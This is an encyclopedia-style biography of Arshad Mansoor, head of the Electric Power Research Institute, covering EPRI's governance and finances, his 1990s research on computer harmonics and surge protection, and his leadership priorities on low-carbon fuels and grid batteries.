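# Arshad Mansoor: engineer and chief executive of the Electric Power Research Institute

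## Education, posts and the institute he leads

Arshad Mansoor is an electrical engineer who runs the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, that does research for the companies that make and deliver electricity. He earned his first degree in Bangladesh and his doctorate in Texas, worked for years on the electrical problems of computers and similar equipment, and became EPRI's president in 2020 and its chief executive in 2021. For most of his career, few people outside the power industry had reason to hear from him. That changed with AI data centers, whose owners want very large amounts of electricity quickly, because EPRI's members are the companies that would have to supply it. Innovation Zero's *Arshad Mansoor*, a conference speaker page, lists two sessions for him in April 2026, one on data centers and the power grid and one on AI and climate.

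A few terms recur in his work. Power delivery means moving electricity from power plants to customers, over high-voltage transmission lines and then lower-voltage distribution lines that run along streets. Power quality is how closely the voltage at a socket keeps to its intended size and to its intended shape, which in the United States is a smooth wave that repeats 60 times a second. A dip lasting a fraction of a second may only make a lamp flicker but still restart a computer. Power electronics are semiconductor circuits that convert electricity from one form to another. A computer's power supply, for example, turns alternating current from the wall into low-voltage direct current. Engineers measure the demand of whole regions, and now of single data centers, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

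### What EPRI is

EPRI was formed in 1972 according to its tax return, or in 1973 according to an older EPRI press release. After a blackout in November 1965 left some 30 million people in the northeastern United States and eastern Canada without power, Congress held hearings on how little research guided the power industry. Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, presented a plan for an independent institute to the Senate Commerce Committee in 1972 and became EPRI's first president.

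EPRI's money comes mostly from power companies, which pay for research programs. In 2024 EPRI took in $503 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Electric Power Research Institute Inc*. About 97% of that was "program services" income, which for EPRI means payment for research, and none of it was donations. The federal government pays for a small part of the work. Audit summaries in ProcurementExpress' *Electric Power Research Institute, Inc* show that EPRI spent about $28 million of federal money in 2024, about 5% of its total spending that year, and about $38 million in 2025. EPRI ran deficits of $13 million to $20 million each year from 2022 to 2024, and its net assets fell from $186 million at the end of 2021 to $139 million at the end of 2024.

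EPRI reported 1,475 employees in its 2024 tax return, which Siviq's *Electric Power Research Institute Inc* reproduces. Its principal offices and laboratories are in Palo Alto, Charlotte (North Carolina), Knoxville (Tennessee) and Lenox (Massachusetts). Mansoor began his EPRI career in Knoxville, where EPRI has a laboratory that it uses to test new devices and applications for members and non-members. EPRI also buys a good deal of research from outside, and in 2024 it paid 390 contractors more than $100,000 each.

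Utilities hold most of the seats on the board. EPRI sorts its voting members into three classes, and under the rules in the 2024 return they fill seats as follows:

- US public power agencies, cooperatives and grid operators elect eight directors.
- Regulated US utilities elect seventeen.
- Foreign utilities and grid operators elect six.
- Two federal power bodies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration, appoint one each.
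- The board's own governance committee appoints seven.

Companies that sell power at unregulated prices and other supporters of the research can join, but they have no vote. EPRI's *Board of Directors Committee Charters* (2024) require sixteen of the seventeen directors from regulated utilities to come from member companies of the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned electric companies. The charters reserve similar seats for the associations for public power and for rural cooperatives.

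A minority of EPRI's directors come from outside the utilities. Its *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) lists 38 people, including executives from the chip company NVIDIA and J.P. Morgan Securities, the head of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a Georgia Tech professor, a retired US Navy officer and a member of Italy's energy regulator. Mansoor is not on the list. The American Public Power Association reported that Michael Innocenzo of the utility group Exelon became chair in May 2026, with Matthew Ketschke of Consolidated Edison as first vice chair. Dan Eggers of the power producer Constellation, whose job title includes "Data Economy", was among the new directors elected that spring.

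The directors hire the chief executive. Their executive committee of up to eleven members reviews Mansoor's performance each year, approves his goals and sets his pay, which came to about $2.9 million in 2024, including benefits and deferred amounts. He therefore answers largely to people whose companies buy EPRI's research. On its tax return, EPRI counts all of its directors as independent, but only in the narrow sense that, roughly, they are not on the payroll and have no large private dealings with the organization. Électricité de France, the French state utility, had an executive on the board in 2024 and was EPRI's best-paid outside contractor that year, at $5.4 million. Under EPRI's stated policy, a director with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision.

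EPRI has no electricity customers or network to run, so it is not a utility. It can publish findings and guidelines but, unlike a regulator, cannot order power companies to follow them. EPRI also differs from a lobby group in its legal status and spending. US tax law treats it as a charitable and scientific organization, to which donations are deductible, whereas the Edison Electric Institute is a business league, as ProPublica's *Edison Electric Institute* records, and exists to promote its members' business. EPRI reported $23,500 in lobbying fees in 2024, out of $516 million in spending. It is still not disinterested, because many of the same companies pay for both organizations and choose directors of both. Its engineering deserves weight as expert work, but its choice of questions will tend to follow what utilities want to know.

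### Education and posts

Mansoor earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology in Dhaka. He then earned a master's degree (1992) and a doctorate (1994) at the University of Texas at Austin, both in electrical engineering with a focus on power systems, according to UNC Institute for the Environment's *2023 Cleantech Keynote Speaker*, the fullest of his published biographies. He later completed two executive courses, the Reactor Technology Course at MIT, on how nuclear plants work, and the Advanced Management Program at Harvard Business School. EPRI (2019) called the Harvard course an "Executive MBA", but later biographies use its actual name, and it does not lead to a degree.

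His posts run in this order. Some of the dates are approximate, for reasons given below.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| By the mid-1990s | Engineer at the Power Electronics Applications Center (PEAC), Knoxville; later its vice president and director of engineering |
| To 2006 | Vice president of EPRI Solutions, an EPRI subsidiary; acting president from mid-2006 |
| About 2006 to 2010 | Vice president for power delivery and utilization, EPRI |
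| 2010 to December 2019 | Senior vice president for research and development, EPRI |
| From 1 January 2020 | President, EPRI |
| From 1 January 2021 | President and chief executive, EPRI |

PEAC was an EPRI offshoot that studied how electronic equipment and the grid affect each other, and most of Mansoor's published papers come from his time there. For much of this period his manager was Mike Howard, whom he later followed into one post after another. Howard came to Knoxville in 1992 to head a local research center. According to The Electricity Forum's *Howard takes reins of EPRI*, that center became EPRI PEAC, then combined with three other research firms to form EPRI Solutions, which later became part of EPRI.

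Mansoor replaced Howard when Howard moved up to EPRI in the spring of 2006 to run research and development. NEI Nuclear Notes' *nuclear energy industry transitions* (2006), a post on the nuclear industry's trade blog, describes Mansoor as "temporarily" taking the role of acting president of EPRI Solutions. Later biographies, such as DTECH's *Arshad Mansoor*, list him as its CEO. Both may describe the same job, in which case "CEO" refers to an interim appointment that probably lasted months.

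Biographies of him also give different dates for when he joined EPRI. The UNC biography gives 1999, which matches the 21 years at EPRI that the United States Energy Association credited him with when he spoke at its forum in September 2020. Three months later, the page for the Department of Energy's podcast *Grid Talk* (2020) gave 2006, when he was said to have joined as vice president for power delivery, and the interviewer said he had been there for 14 years. Neither date fits his technical papers, which place him at PEAC by the mid-1990s.

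These sources most likely count from different events, though no document confirms this. Mansoor seems to have joined PEAC, then a separate organization, soon after his doctorate, and to have moved onto EPRI's own staff in 2006 as EPRI absorbed EPRI Solutions. People at EPRI did describe such a move as joining EPRI. The Electricity Forum's *Two new VPs to take the reins at EPRI* describes Mark McGranaghan, a colleague who made the same move, as a vice president of EPRI Solutions "prior to joining EPRI". The year 1999 is harder to explain. It could be when PEAC came under EPRI's ownership, or the date from which EPRI counts his service. The name EPRI was not always used this strictly, since the 2006 blog post already calls him an EPRI vice president, of engineering.

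Mansoor next rose from vice president for power delivery and utilization to senior vice president for research and development, most likely around September 2010. He held the new post for more than nine years, in charge of programs with more than $350 million a year in funding. The notice of his promotion, North American Windpower's *EPRI Announces Leadership Changes*, is undated, but Mansoor replaced Howard, who was leaving the post to become chief executive. According to the Electricity Forum, Howard took over as chief executive in September, eighteen years after he arrived in Knoxville, which makes it 2010. EPRI's own 2019 release dates Howard's tenure from 2011, so Mansoor's promotion might have come a year later. But the notice has Mansoor temporarily filling his old job until EPRI found a replacement, and McGranaghan took over that job on 1 January 2011, so Mansoor must have been promoted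 before the end of 2010.

### The succession of 2019 to 2021

Mansoor became president of EPRI on 1 January 2020. EPRI had announced on 22 November 2019 that its board had chosen him after a national search. Howard had been both president and chief executive, but the board split the two jobs and he stayed on as chief executive. Mansoor reported to him, keeping charge of research while taking on more of the corporate side. Many accounts say Mansoor became president and chief executive in 2019, but he held neither title that year.

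In August 2020, the board unanimously elected Mansoor chief executive from 1 January 2021, the day after Howard's retirement. The announcement in the trade magazine Pumps & Systems may well be the source of the wrong date, because it describes Mansoor as president "since November 2019", the month his appointment was announced rather than the month it took effect. The Department of Energy page from December 2020 captions him "President and CEO" a month early, though its text gives the correct date for the handover.

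EPRI's tax return for 2019 lists Howard as president and CEO and Mansoor as a senior vice president. The 2020 return lists Mansoor as "President Beg 01/20" and Howard as chief executive until December. Returns from 2021 onward list Mansoor as chief executive.

A 2026 World Energy Council press release about the new chair of its US committee quoted him as EPRI's president and CEO. There is no sign of a successor as of early December 2026.

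## Engineering research on computers, surges and the grid

Mansoor's best-documented engineering research dates from the 1990s. He studied how much large numbers of computers distort the current on the grid, and how much of a lightning surge can reach the equipment inside a building. In both cases, he and his co-authors found that a common way of estimating the effect overstated it, but only under certain conditions. Biographies also credit him with five US patents.

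### How a computer distorts the current

A desktop computer of the 1990s took all its energy in short pulses, 120 a second, whereas a heater draws a smooth wave of current that follows the voltage. The rectifier, the part of the computer's power supply that made direct current, caused these pulses. It was a bridge of diodes, which let current through in only one direction, followed by a capacitor, which stored charge. The capacitor stayed charged to nearly the peak of the supply voltage, so current could flow in only when the supply rose above that level, briefly near the top of each half-cycle.

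Any repeating wave is the sum of smooth waves at its basic frequency and at whole multiples of it, called harmonics. On a 60-hertz grid, the 3rd harmonic is at 180 hertz and the 5th at 300. A computer produces only odd harmonics because its positive and negative pulses mirror each other. *The Potential Effects of Single-Phase Power Electronic-Based Loads on Power System Distortion* (2003), EPRI's account of the whole project, gives figures for a typical 100-watt computer on a clean supply. Its 3rd harmonic was 88% as large as its 60-hertz current, its 5th 68% and its 7th 44%. Its total harmonic distortion, the usual summary figure, was 122%. This measures the combined size of all the harmonics as a percentage of the 60-hertz current.

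Harmonic currents do little or no useful work, but they heat the wiring. In a later textbook, *Understanding Power System Harmonics* (2012), Mack Grady, the University of Texas professor who led the harmonics project, calculates that a computer with 100% distortion causes twice the wiring losses of a load that draws the same 60-hertz current without harmonics. The 3rd harmonic can also overload the neutral wire in large buildings, which receive power in three phases a third of a cycle apart. The 60-hertz currents of the three phases largely cancel in the neutral wire they share. But a third of a cycle at 60 hertz is a full cycle at 180 hertz, the frequency of the 3rd harmonic, so the 3rd-harmonic currents add up in that wire.

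One computer is too small a load to trouble a power company. To estimate the effect of thousands, engineers usually multiplied one device's harmonics by the number of devices. This method, called fixed current injection, assumes that all the devices' harmonics peak at the same moment and that each device's current keeps the same shape however the voltage changes. In *An investigation of harmonics attenuation and diversity among distributed single-phase power electronic loads* (1995), Mansoor, Grady and colleagues tested both assumptions with a mathematical model of the rectifier.

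### Attenuation and diversity

Attenuation is the reduction in each device's harmonics when many devices share a supply. Wires and transformers have impedance, which opposes alternating current, so the voltage drops as current passes through them. When many computers draw their pulses of current together, the drop comes at the peak of the voltage wave and flattens it. The diodes then start conducting earlier and conduct for longer. This makes each pulse broader and lower, so it contains less harmonic current.

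The shape of the supply voltage affects current distortion more than the amount of voltage distortion does. In EPRI's simulation of a 3-kilowatt heat pump with a variable-speed motor, a 10% 3rd harmonic in the supply voltage produced 55% current distortion when the harmonic flattened the voltage peak and 88% when it sharpened the peak.

The attenuation factor for harmonic number *h* is

$$AF_h = \frac{I_h^{N}}{N \cdot I_h^{1}}$$

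where $I_h^{N}$ is the harmonic current that *N* identical devices draw together and $I_h^{1}$ is what one draws alone. A factor of 1 means no attenuation. In simulations with up to fifteen 100-watt devices, the factor for the 3rd harmonic fell only to between 0.8 and 0.9, but total distortion fell to about half of what simple addition would give. The halving is an extreme case. EPRI acknowledged that the simulation had put too much of the wiring in the shared path, which pushed voltage distortion to an unrealistic 11%.

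Diversity is the partial cancellation of harmonic currents that are out of step with each other. Its factor is

$$DF_h = \frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} \vec{I}_h^{\,i}\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\vec{I}_h^{\,i}\right|}$$

The numerator adds the currents of the *N* devices as arrows whose directions represent the currents' timing, and the denominator adds only the arrows' lengths. The factor is 1 if all the currents are in step and 0 if they cancel completely.

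Small differences in timing matter much more for high harmonics than for low ones. Grady's textbook shows that delaying a wave by some angle shifts its *k*th harmonic by *k* times that angle. If two equal loads are 5 degrees apart, or about a quarter of a millisecond, their 3rd harmonics differ by 15 degrees and their 13th by 65. For two equal currents, the diversity factor is the cosine of half the angle between them, so it is 0.99 for the 3rd harmonic, which is almost no cancellation, and 0.84 for the 13th. A gap of about 14 degrees would eliminate the 13th harmonic but leave 94% of the 3rd.

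Real devices differ in more than timing, so the team ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn properties. They simulated groups of 5 to 60 variable-speed heat pumps, with 300 trials for each group size. When only the power level varied, between 20% and 100% of the maximum, the factor for large groups was 1.00 for the 3rd harmonic, 0.86 for the 7th and 0.46 for the 13th. When the wiring and capacitors varied too, these fell to 0.97, 0.59 and 0.12. Differences in wiring impedance spread the currents out the most, and differences in the capacitors had very little effect.

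These factors are probably too low for real heat pumps. The simulation treated each heat pump as independent, but heat pumps on one street face the same weather and will tend to run at similar power. EPRI listed this among the questions for later research.

### An office full of computers

*Predicting the net harmonic currents produced by large numbers of distributed single-phase computer loads* (Mansoor, Grady and colleagues, 1995) combined the two effects for a building full of desktop computers. To choose realistic values, the team measured six models that drew between 55 and 155 watts, and plugged one computer into 34 different wall outlets. The timing of the harmonics varied far less between outlets than between models, so cancellation in an office comes mainly from the mix of machines. At every outlet, the voltage wave was already flatter than it should have been.

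The simulated building had many 120-volt circuits, each with one to five computers, all fed by one transformer. The program first calculated each computer's current with an undistorted supply voltage, then added the currents, allowing for their timing. Next, it calculated how the total current would distort the voltage at the transformer and used that voltage to recalculate each computer's current. It repeated this until the voltage settled, usually within 10 to 20 rounds.

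The results below are in amps of harmonic current per kilowatt of computer load. "Light load" means that a short circuit at the transformer would draw 120 times the computers' 60-hertz current, and "heavy load" means 40 times.

| | One computer, clean supply | Many, clean supply | Many, light load | Many, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd harmonic | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 5th harmonic | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
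| 7th harmonic | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 9th harmonic | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Current distortion | 122% | 115% | 101% | 84% |
| Voltage distortion at transformer | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 5.8% |

Diversity alone causes the drop from the first column to the second. Attenuation, which grows as the load on the transformer increases, causes most of the further drop. On a heavily loaded transformer, simple addition overstates the 7th harmonic about fourfold. It overstates the 3rd by only 12%, so it was still fairly accurate for an engineer worried about an overloaded neutral wire.

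Attenuation happens only because the voltage has become distorted. Grady's textbook gives 5% as the usual limit for acceptable voltage distortion, and distortion at the heavily loaded transformer already exceeds that. EPRI also warned that, despite attenuation, harmonics can still get worse as the number of such devices grows.

The basic rectifier model agreed well with laboratory measurements. It predicted current distortion of 126% on an ordinary supply, compared with a measured 121%, and 79% on a deliberately distorted supply, compared with a measured 83%. *Reduction of the net harmonic current produced by single-phase non-linear loads* (1998) soon supported the main finding, that engineers who ignore the impedance of the supply will overestimate the harmonics. The study used different software and its own laboratory tests, and covered compact fluorescent lamps as well as other electronic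 loads. It also addressed a case that Mansoor and Grady had left open, and showed that mixing different types of device can reduce the distortion further.

Grady describes a running argument between manufacturers and utilities over how much distortion to allow and who should deal with it. Manufacturers can build equipment that draws a smooth current, but at a significant cost. A lower estimate of the total weakens the case for imposing strict limits on them. Two power companies, Reliant Energy and Salt River Project, funded the research along with EPRI, so a higher estimate would have suited the sponsors better.

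Mansoor most likely did the modelling, on a project that Grady directed. Mansoor is the first author of both 1995 papers, while EPRI's report lists Grady as principal investigator and Mansoor as investigator. One passage in the report calls it "this thesis", so much of the text probably comes from Mansoor's doctoral dissertation.

### Surges and long cables

A surge, such as one from a nearby lightning strike, can reach thousands of amps but is over in microseconds, whereas harmonics last as long as a device is switched on. The usual defence is a surge-protective device. The most common kind contains a varistor, a component that barely conducts at normal voltage but conducts heavily above a threshold. Many people plug one into a wall outlet, at the far end of the building's wiring. In the 1990s some engineers on standards committees wanted such devices to withstand larger currents. In *Driving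 High Surge Currents into Long Cables*, Mansoor and Martzloff (1997) replied that currents that large often could not reach the outlet. François Martzloff was a surge specialist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, and had earlier spent 29 years at General Electric.

Their argument rests on one formula. A cable has inductance, which opposes any change in current, and the voltage needed to force a change through it is

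$$V = L \frac{di}{dt}$$

where *L* is the inductance and *di/dt* is how fast the current rises. Longer cables have more inductance, and larger or steeper surges rise faster. The figures in the paper imply about half a microhenry of inductance per metre, or 5 microhenries for a 10-metre cable. A surge that peaks at 5,000 amps in about 10 microseconds rises at up to 850 amps per microsecond, so the cable alone needs more than 4,000 volts. With the varistor's own voltage added, the full model gave 5,200.

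All that voltage appears at the building's entrance, where the wiring connects to the outside supply. Gaps between metal parts there can typically withstand 6,000 to 10,000 volts. Above that, a spark jumps the gap, and the rest of the surge flows across it instead of continuing down the cable.

To test this, the team connected a varistor to 9 metres of ordinary household cable and injected surges at the other end. When sparking was prevented, a surge of 2,000 amps reached the varistor, and the voltage at the entrance peaked near the start of the surge, when the current was rising fastest. They then added an adjustable gap at the entrance. Their generator was too weak to reach 6,000 volts on such a short cable, so they set the gap to spark at 2,000 volts. It sparked after about one microsecond and diverted the surge.

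They reproduced these tests in EMTP, a standard program for simulating sudden events in power systems, and used the model to try longer cables and larger surges with the gap set at 6,000 volts. *Surge Protection in Low-Voltage AC Power Circuits*, an anthology of Martzloff's papers (2002), reprints the results. In each cell below, the first number is the voltage needed at the entrance to drive the full surge down the cable, and the second is the energy that reaches the varistor.

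| Peak of surge | 10 m cable | 30 m cable | 50 m cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 amps | 2.3 kV; 17 J | 5.8 kV; 17 J | 9.3 kV; 0.07 J |
| 3,000 amps | 3.3 kV; 27 J | 8.5 kV; 0.13 J | 13.7 kV; 0.03 J |
| 5,000 amps | 5.2 kV; 51 J | 13.9 kV; 0.03 J | 22.7 kV; 0.02 J |
| 7,000 amps | 7.2 kV; 0.67 J | 19.4 kV; 0.02 J | 31.6 kV; 0.01 J |
| 10,000 amps | 10.1 kV; 0.22 J | 27.0 kV; 0.02 J | 45.0 kV; 0.01 J |

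Raising the surge on the 10-metre cable from 5,000 to 7,000 amps cuts the energy in the varistor from 51 joules to less than one, which explains the paper's subtitle, "More Begets Less". Once the gap fires, the varistor absorbs only the energy already stored in the cable, which is half the inductance times the square of the current. A steeper surge or a longer cable makes the gap fire sooner, before much current has built up. The worst surge for the varistor is therefore one just too weak to make the gap fire, and testing only the largest surge would miss it.

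Mansoor and Martzloff concluded that physics limits the current that a device at the end of a circuit needs to withstand, and that committees should take this limit into account. They also advised describing a surge by its steepest rate of rise, since the usual figure, the rise time, can mislead. When they quadrupled the nominal rise time, the voltage at the entrance fell by only about half.

The exact limit depends on the voltage at which the gap fires. If the wiring withstood 10,000 volts instead of 6,000, the 7,000-amp surge would travel the whole 10 metres and the varistor would have to absorb all of it. The argument also changes if the building has a protective device at its entrance, which most then lacked, because that device would take over the role of the gap. In a published comment, Mat Darveniza of the University of Queensland accepted the reasoning and added two examples. In one,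 a substation fed by a cable is most at risk from a surge just too small to trigger the protection where the cable begins.

The underlying idea was Martzloff's and was some twenty years old. A companion volume of the anthology (Martzloff 2002) reprints his 1976 General Electric report on tests in which the voltage drop along household wiring set off a surge arrester at the entrance and protected a varistor at an outlet. The 1997 paper added the case in which no arrester is installed and the ordinary gaps in the wiring serve the same purpose, along with a model that could cover many cables and surges. Kermit Phipps, a colleague of Mansoor's at PEAC, made the measurements. Mansoor probably did much of the modelling, since he listed EMTP models among his interests, but the paper contains no credit for that work.

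### Other checks on surge standards

Mansoor and Martzloff wrote together from 1995 until at least 2002, and much of their work compared proposed standards with what happens in ordinary buildings. In a 1996 conference paper with Doni Nastasi, also of PEAC, they used light bulbs as surge detectors. They found that a surge of only 800 volts could destroy a 120-volt bulb if it came at the peak of the supply wave, and that few bulbs survived more than 1,200 to 1,500 volts. They reasoned that surges above 1,500 volts cannot be frequent, because households do not report mass bulb failures. Martzloff and Nastasi later repeated the tests with a laboratory in Austria, without Mansoor. The Austrian threshold for the same type of bulb was higher, at 1,100 volts, but the bulbs failed in the same way.

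The 1996 paper also explains why surveys had recorded ever weaker surges since the 1960s. So many buildings now contained protective devices that monitors were measuring the voltage left after those devices had limited the surge. This became the subject of a 1999 paper with Phipps, "The Fallacy of Monitoring Surge Voltages". The explanation also weakens the light-bulb argument somewhat, because a protective device elsewhere in the house could have saved the bulbs too.

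Their main paper of 1998 used EMTP to simulate a 100,000-amp lightning strike on a building and compared national practices for earthing the neutral wire. In the American arrangement, which connects the neutral to the ground at every building, the protective device on each live wire carried 20% to 26% of the current. In a two-wire system that earths the neutral only at the transformer, the device on the neutral could carry 51%. They wrote that the building's own earth connection took nowhere near the 50% that some proposed standards assumed. This was true of most of their scenarios but not all, as the results ranged from 21% to 48%.

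They also questioned whether standards should require devices to survive such a strike. A long surge, which took 350 microseconds to fall to half its peak, put 3,500 joules into a set of varistors rated for 800. A shorter surge, used in many standards, put in only 200. Peter Hasse and Josef Birkl of the German surge-protection company Dehn + Söhne replied that their simulations matched the current waveforms well, but that international rules did not permit designing lightning protection around the shorter surge. Martzloff answered that experts had not agreed on which surge to use. He and Mansoor had pointed to the apparently low failure rate of devices that American utilities had already installed. But they had no systematic failure data, and their paper proposed that someone collect it.

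## Managing EPRI's research

From 2006, Mansoor managed research more than he did it. As vice president for power delivery and utilization, he stayed close to his own field. According to North American Windpower, his promotion in 2010 broadened his portfolio to cover renewable, fossil and nuclear power plants, transmission and distribution, energy efficiency, electric transportation and the environment. Few public accounts connect him personally with any one program of those years. In Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Energy People* (2017), he described his priority only in general terms, as ensuring that electricity could keep driving economic growth.

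EPRI's members choose and pay for research program by program, so its managers cannot decide alone what to study. In a 2025 price list, EPRI offered East Kentucky Power Cooperative its program on the life of gas turbines for $36,810, a 15% discount on the posted price. The cooperative could buy the whole program on overhead transmission lines for $162,822, or only the part on lightning for $17,096. Extras included a $14,000 interest group on eels and $462,000 trials of circuit breakers without sulfur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas. Sharing costs gives a small cooperative access to research it could not afford alone, but presumably also means that a subject needs enough paying members to survive.

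### From the laboratory to the power company

Mansoor explained how he thinks EPRI should work in a November 2020 interview for the Energy Department's podcast *Grid Talk*, published by its host as Rosenberg (2020), *Shaping Tomorrow's Electric Research*. He expected most early technical advances to come from universities, national laboratories and start-ups. EPRI's job was to get the useful ones from there into wide use, in roughly these steps:

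1. EPRI scans those places for new technology, and checks that it is not duplicating work already under way.
2. Its staff vet what they find and pick out the most promising ideas.
3. EPRI brings together a group of utilities to back the work.
4. The group tries the technology on a limited scale and learns how to deploy it.
5. EPRI writes a requirements document, a common specification of what the equipment must do, which any utility can then use when it buys.

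After that, he said, capital has to come in. Patents play a small part. Asked about his own five patents, Mansoor said that EPRI wants to be independent of anybody's patent and sometimes patents an invention to make it available to the public.

The method depends on utilities having similar problems. Mansoor said that almost a third of EPRI's research money came from utilities outside the United States, and that utilities everywhere plan, operate and protect their power systems in much the same way. A utility can therefore use the results of a trial in another country instead of repeating the trial.

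His main example was the advanced light water reactor, an improved version of the usual reactor cooled by ordinary water. He said that EPRI brought the industry together in the early 1980s to write one set of requirements for such reactors, and that nuclear power became the country's largest carbon-free energy source as a result. The dates do not support that, because utilities had ordered every reactor running in the United States in 2020 before the project began. The country's first large reactors of the newer generation, two units at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, entered service only in 2023 and 2024. The requirements may well have helped designers, but the example also shows how long capital can take to arrive after EPRI has finished its work. Mansoor still wanted to repeat the exercise, and said in Rosenberg (2023), *Arshad Mansoor Interview*, that EPRI had to make sure the industry agreed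 on one set of requirements for the next reactors.

### Priorities as chief executive

Weeks before he became chief executive, Mansoor told Rosenberg that EPRI would keep the same mission but would have to move faster. He talked most about low-carbon fuels, grids with few rotating generators, and changing weather.

In a conventional power station, a heavy generator turns in step with all the others on the grid, and their speed sets the grid's frequency. Solar panels, batteries and modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic circuits that have to produce the alternating current themselves. Mansoor asked what frequency would mean once 60% to 80% of generation came through inverters. Another worry was that protective equipment recognises a short circuit by the very large current that rotating generators feed into it, and inverters supply much less. EPRI had just joined an international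 consortium on these problems, along with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the grid operators of Australia, California and Texas. Mansoor thought the problems could all be overcome if utilities made the change carefully.

He argued that engineers plan a power system around the weather they expect, and that the weather in 2040 will differ from that in 1940. An outage will also do more harm by then, because people will use electricity for more things. A family with two electric cars, for example, needs the grid to travel. He wanted stronger power lines and more underground ones, and saw a role for microgrids, small local networks that can keep running when the main grid fails.

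He also asked how far toxic fumes from a damaged battery might spread and what to do with worn-out solar panels. EPRI's 2025 price list includes a $65,000 project on deciding when old panels count as hazardous waste.

By December 2023 Mansoor had summed up his approach in two slogans, which he explained to Rosenberg. One of them, "Optionality cannot be optional", meant that governments and companies should develop every low-carbon technology instead of betting on a few. Wind and solar might be enough in one country, while another would need nuclear power, or carbon capture if it had suitable rock for storing the carbon dioxide.

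"Prudence over pace" was about how fast to clean up the electricity supply. Transport and industry are meant to cut their emissions largely by switching to electricity, and Mansoor feared that they would put off switching if power became expensive or unreliable. That risk is real, but going slowly means that emissions must be cut faster later, as his own figures show. When the United States pledged in 2021 to halve its emissions from their 2005 level by 2030, EPRI calculated that it would have to cut them three times as fast as before. Two years later, he said, the required rate had risen to five times as fast. He looked to transport for quicker progress, and complained that the 2023 UN climate conference had hardly discussed how countries were doing on their earlier pledges.

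### The Low-Carbon Resources Initiative

The largest new project of this period was the Low-Carbon Resources Initiative, which Mansoor called a "moonshot". It studies fuels, including hydrogen and ammonia, that could replace oil and gas in power plants and in activities that are hard to run directly on electricity, such as making cement, flying and shipping. Producers can make both hydrogen and ammonia with clean electricity.

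EPRI started the Low-Carbon Resources Initiative in August 2020 with the Gas Technology Institute, now GTI Energy, a research organization for the gas industry. GTI (2020) announced a five-year program with 18 anchor sponsors. According to *EPRI, GTI Launch Low-Carbon Initiative* (Crolius, 2020), it began with $10 million and a target of $100 million. EPRI (2021) reported that it had more than $111 million from 39 sponsors by April 2021. The oil company ConocoPhillips was among the members that later brought the total above 50, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Low Carbon Resources Initiative surpasses 50 members with new additions*.

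Much of the funded work was paper studies and software. EPRI's *Summary of Deliverables* lists about 70 reports and tools on hydrogen alone by mid-2023, from assessments of individual manufacturers' equipment to a review of underground storage sites. Only marked items are free to the public. GTI Energy's *Low-Carbon Resources Initiative (LCRI)* describes other work, including safety guidance for power plants that use hydrogen, a study of how hydrogen affects gas meters, and a free online course.

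The initiative also backed trials on real equipment. The categories on a slide in *Research Driven Energy-Transition* (Varhegyi, 2025) add up to 29 demonstrations and tests, finished or under way. Six used hydrogen to generate power, three tested how ammonia burns, and three concerned carbon capture. Several were only starting in 2024 or 2025, near the end of the original five years.

The best-documented trial took place at a gas-fired power plant in Brentwood, on Long Island, between autumn 2021 and spring 2022. The plant's owner ran the trial, and the initiative helped design the project and advised on the technical evaluation. Engineers fed the existing turbine natural gas mixed with 5% to 40% hydrogen. At 35% hydrogen, according to the New York Power Authority (2022), carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 14%. The fall was smaller than the hydrogen share because engineers usually measure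 such blends by volume, and a cubic metre of hydrogen holds only about 30% as much energy as a cubic metre of natural gas, so hydrogen was supplying about 14% of the energy.

The turbine ran stably, and the plant's existing controls kept other pollutants within permit limits. But the project report listed obstacles to using the blend routinely, including the volume of hydrogen required, restrictive codes and the industry's lack of experience. A trial at Sharm El-Sheikh in Egypt used at most 5% hydrogen, which supplied about 2% of the fuel's energy. EPRI acknowledged that it was hard to draw conclusions about turbines from a blend with so little hydrogen.

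GTI Energy says the initiative aims to get technologies ready within a decade, for use between 2030 and 2050. The work so far does not amount to hydrogen at scale, but the initiative did not promise that by now.

The initiative's other main product is a computer model of how the United States could reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The updated results, in EPRI's *LCRI Net-Zero 2050* (2024), support Mansoor's slogan about options, since reaching the target costs less when more technologies are available. The model could not have shown the opposite, because it selects the cheapest mix, and an extra technology can only lower the cost or leave it unchanged. It is more informative about how much each option is worth and where. For instance, nuclear power and hydrogen made with electricity matter more in its results when carbon storage is limited.

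### The 30-gigawatt estimate

In 2020 Mansoor told Rosenberg that, according to EPRI's analysis, the US grid would need 30 gigawatts of flexible resources by 2030. Such resources can quickly raise or lower supply or demand, for example when the wind drops. Mansoor expected the flexibility to come from batteries and from customers who shift their use of power.

The United States had only 1.65 gigawatts of large batteries at the end of 2020 (Energy Information Administration (EIA), *U.S. large-scale battery storage capacity up 35% in 2020*, 2021). The total exceeded 26 gigawatts in 2024 (EIA, *U.S. battery storage capacity increased 66 per cent in 2024*, 2025). It reached 43.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and nearly 52 by the middle of 2026 (EIA, *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years*, 2026). Batteries alone therefore passed 30 gigawatts in 2025, about five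 years early, and operators plan to add another 54 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

Mansoor correctly predicted that batteries would soon stop being demonstration projects. He had expected utilities to treat them as ordinary equipment, like transformers, within three to six years. His estimate of 30 gigawatts is harder to judge because it described what the grid would need, not what companies would build. Owners can profit by charging batteries when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so they may build more or less than the grid requires. Gigawatts also don't measure how long the supply lasts, and most grid batteries can run at full power for only a few hours.

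### Roles outside EPRI

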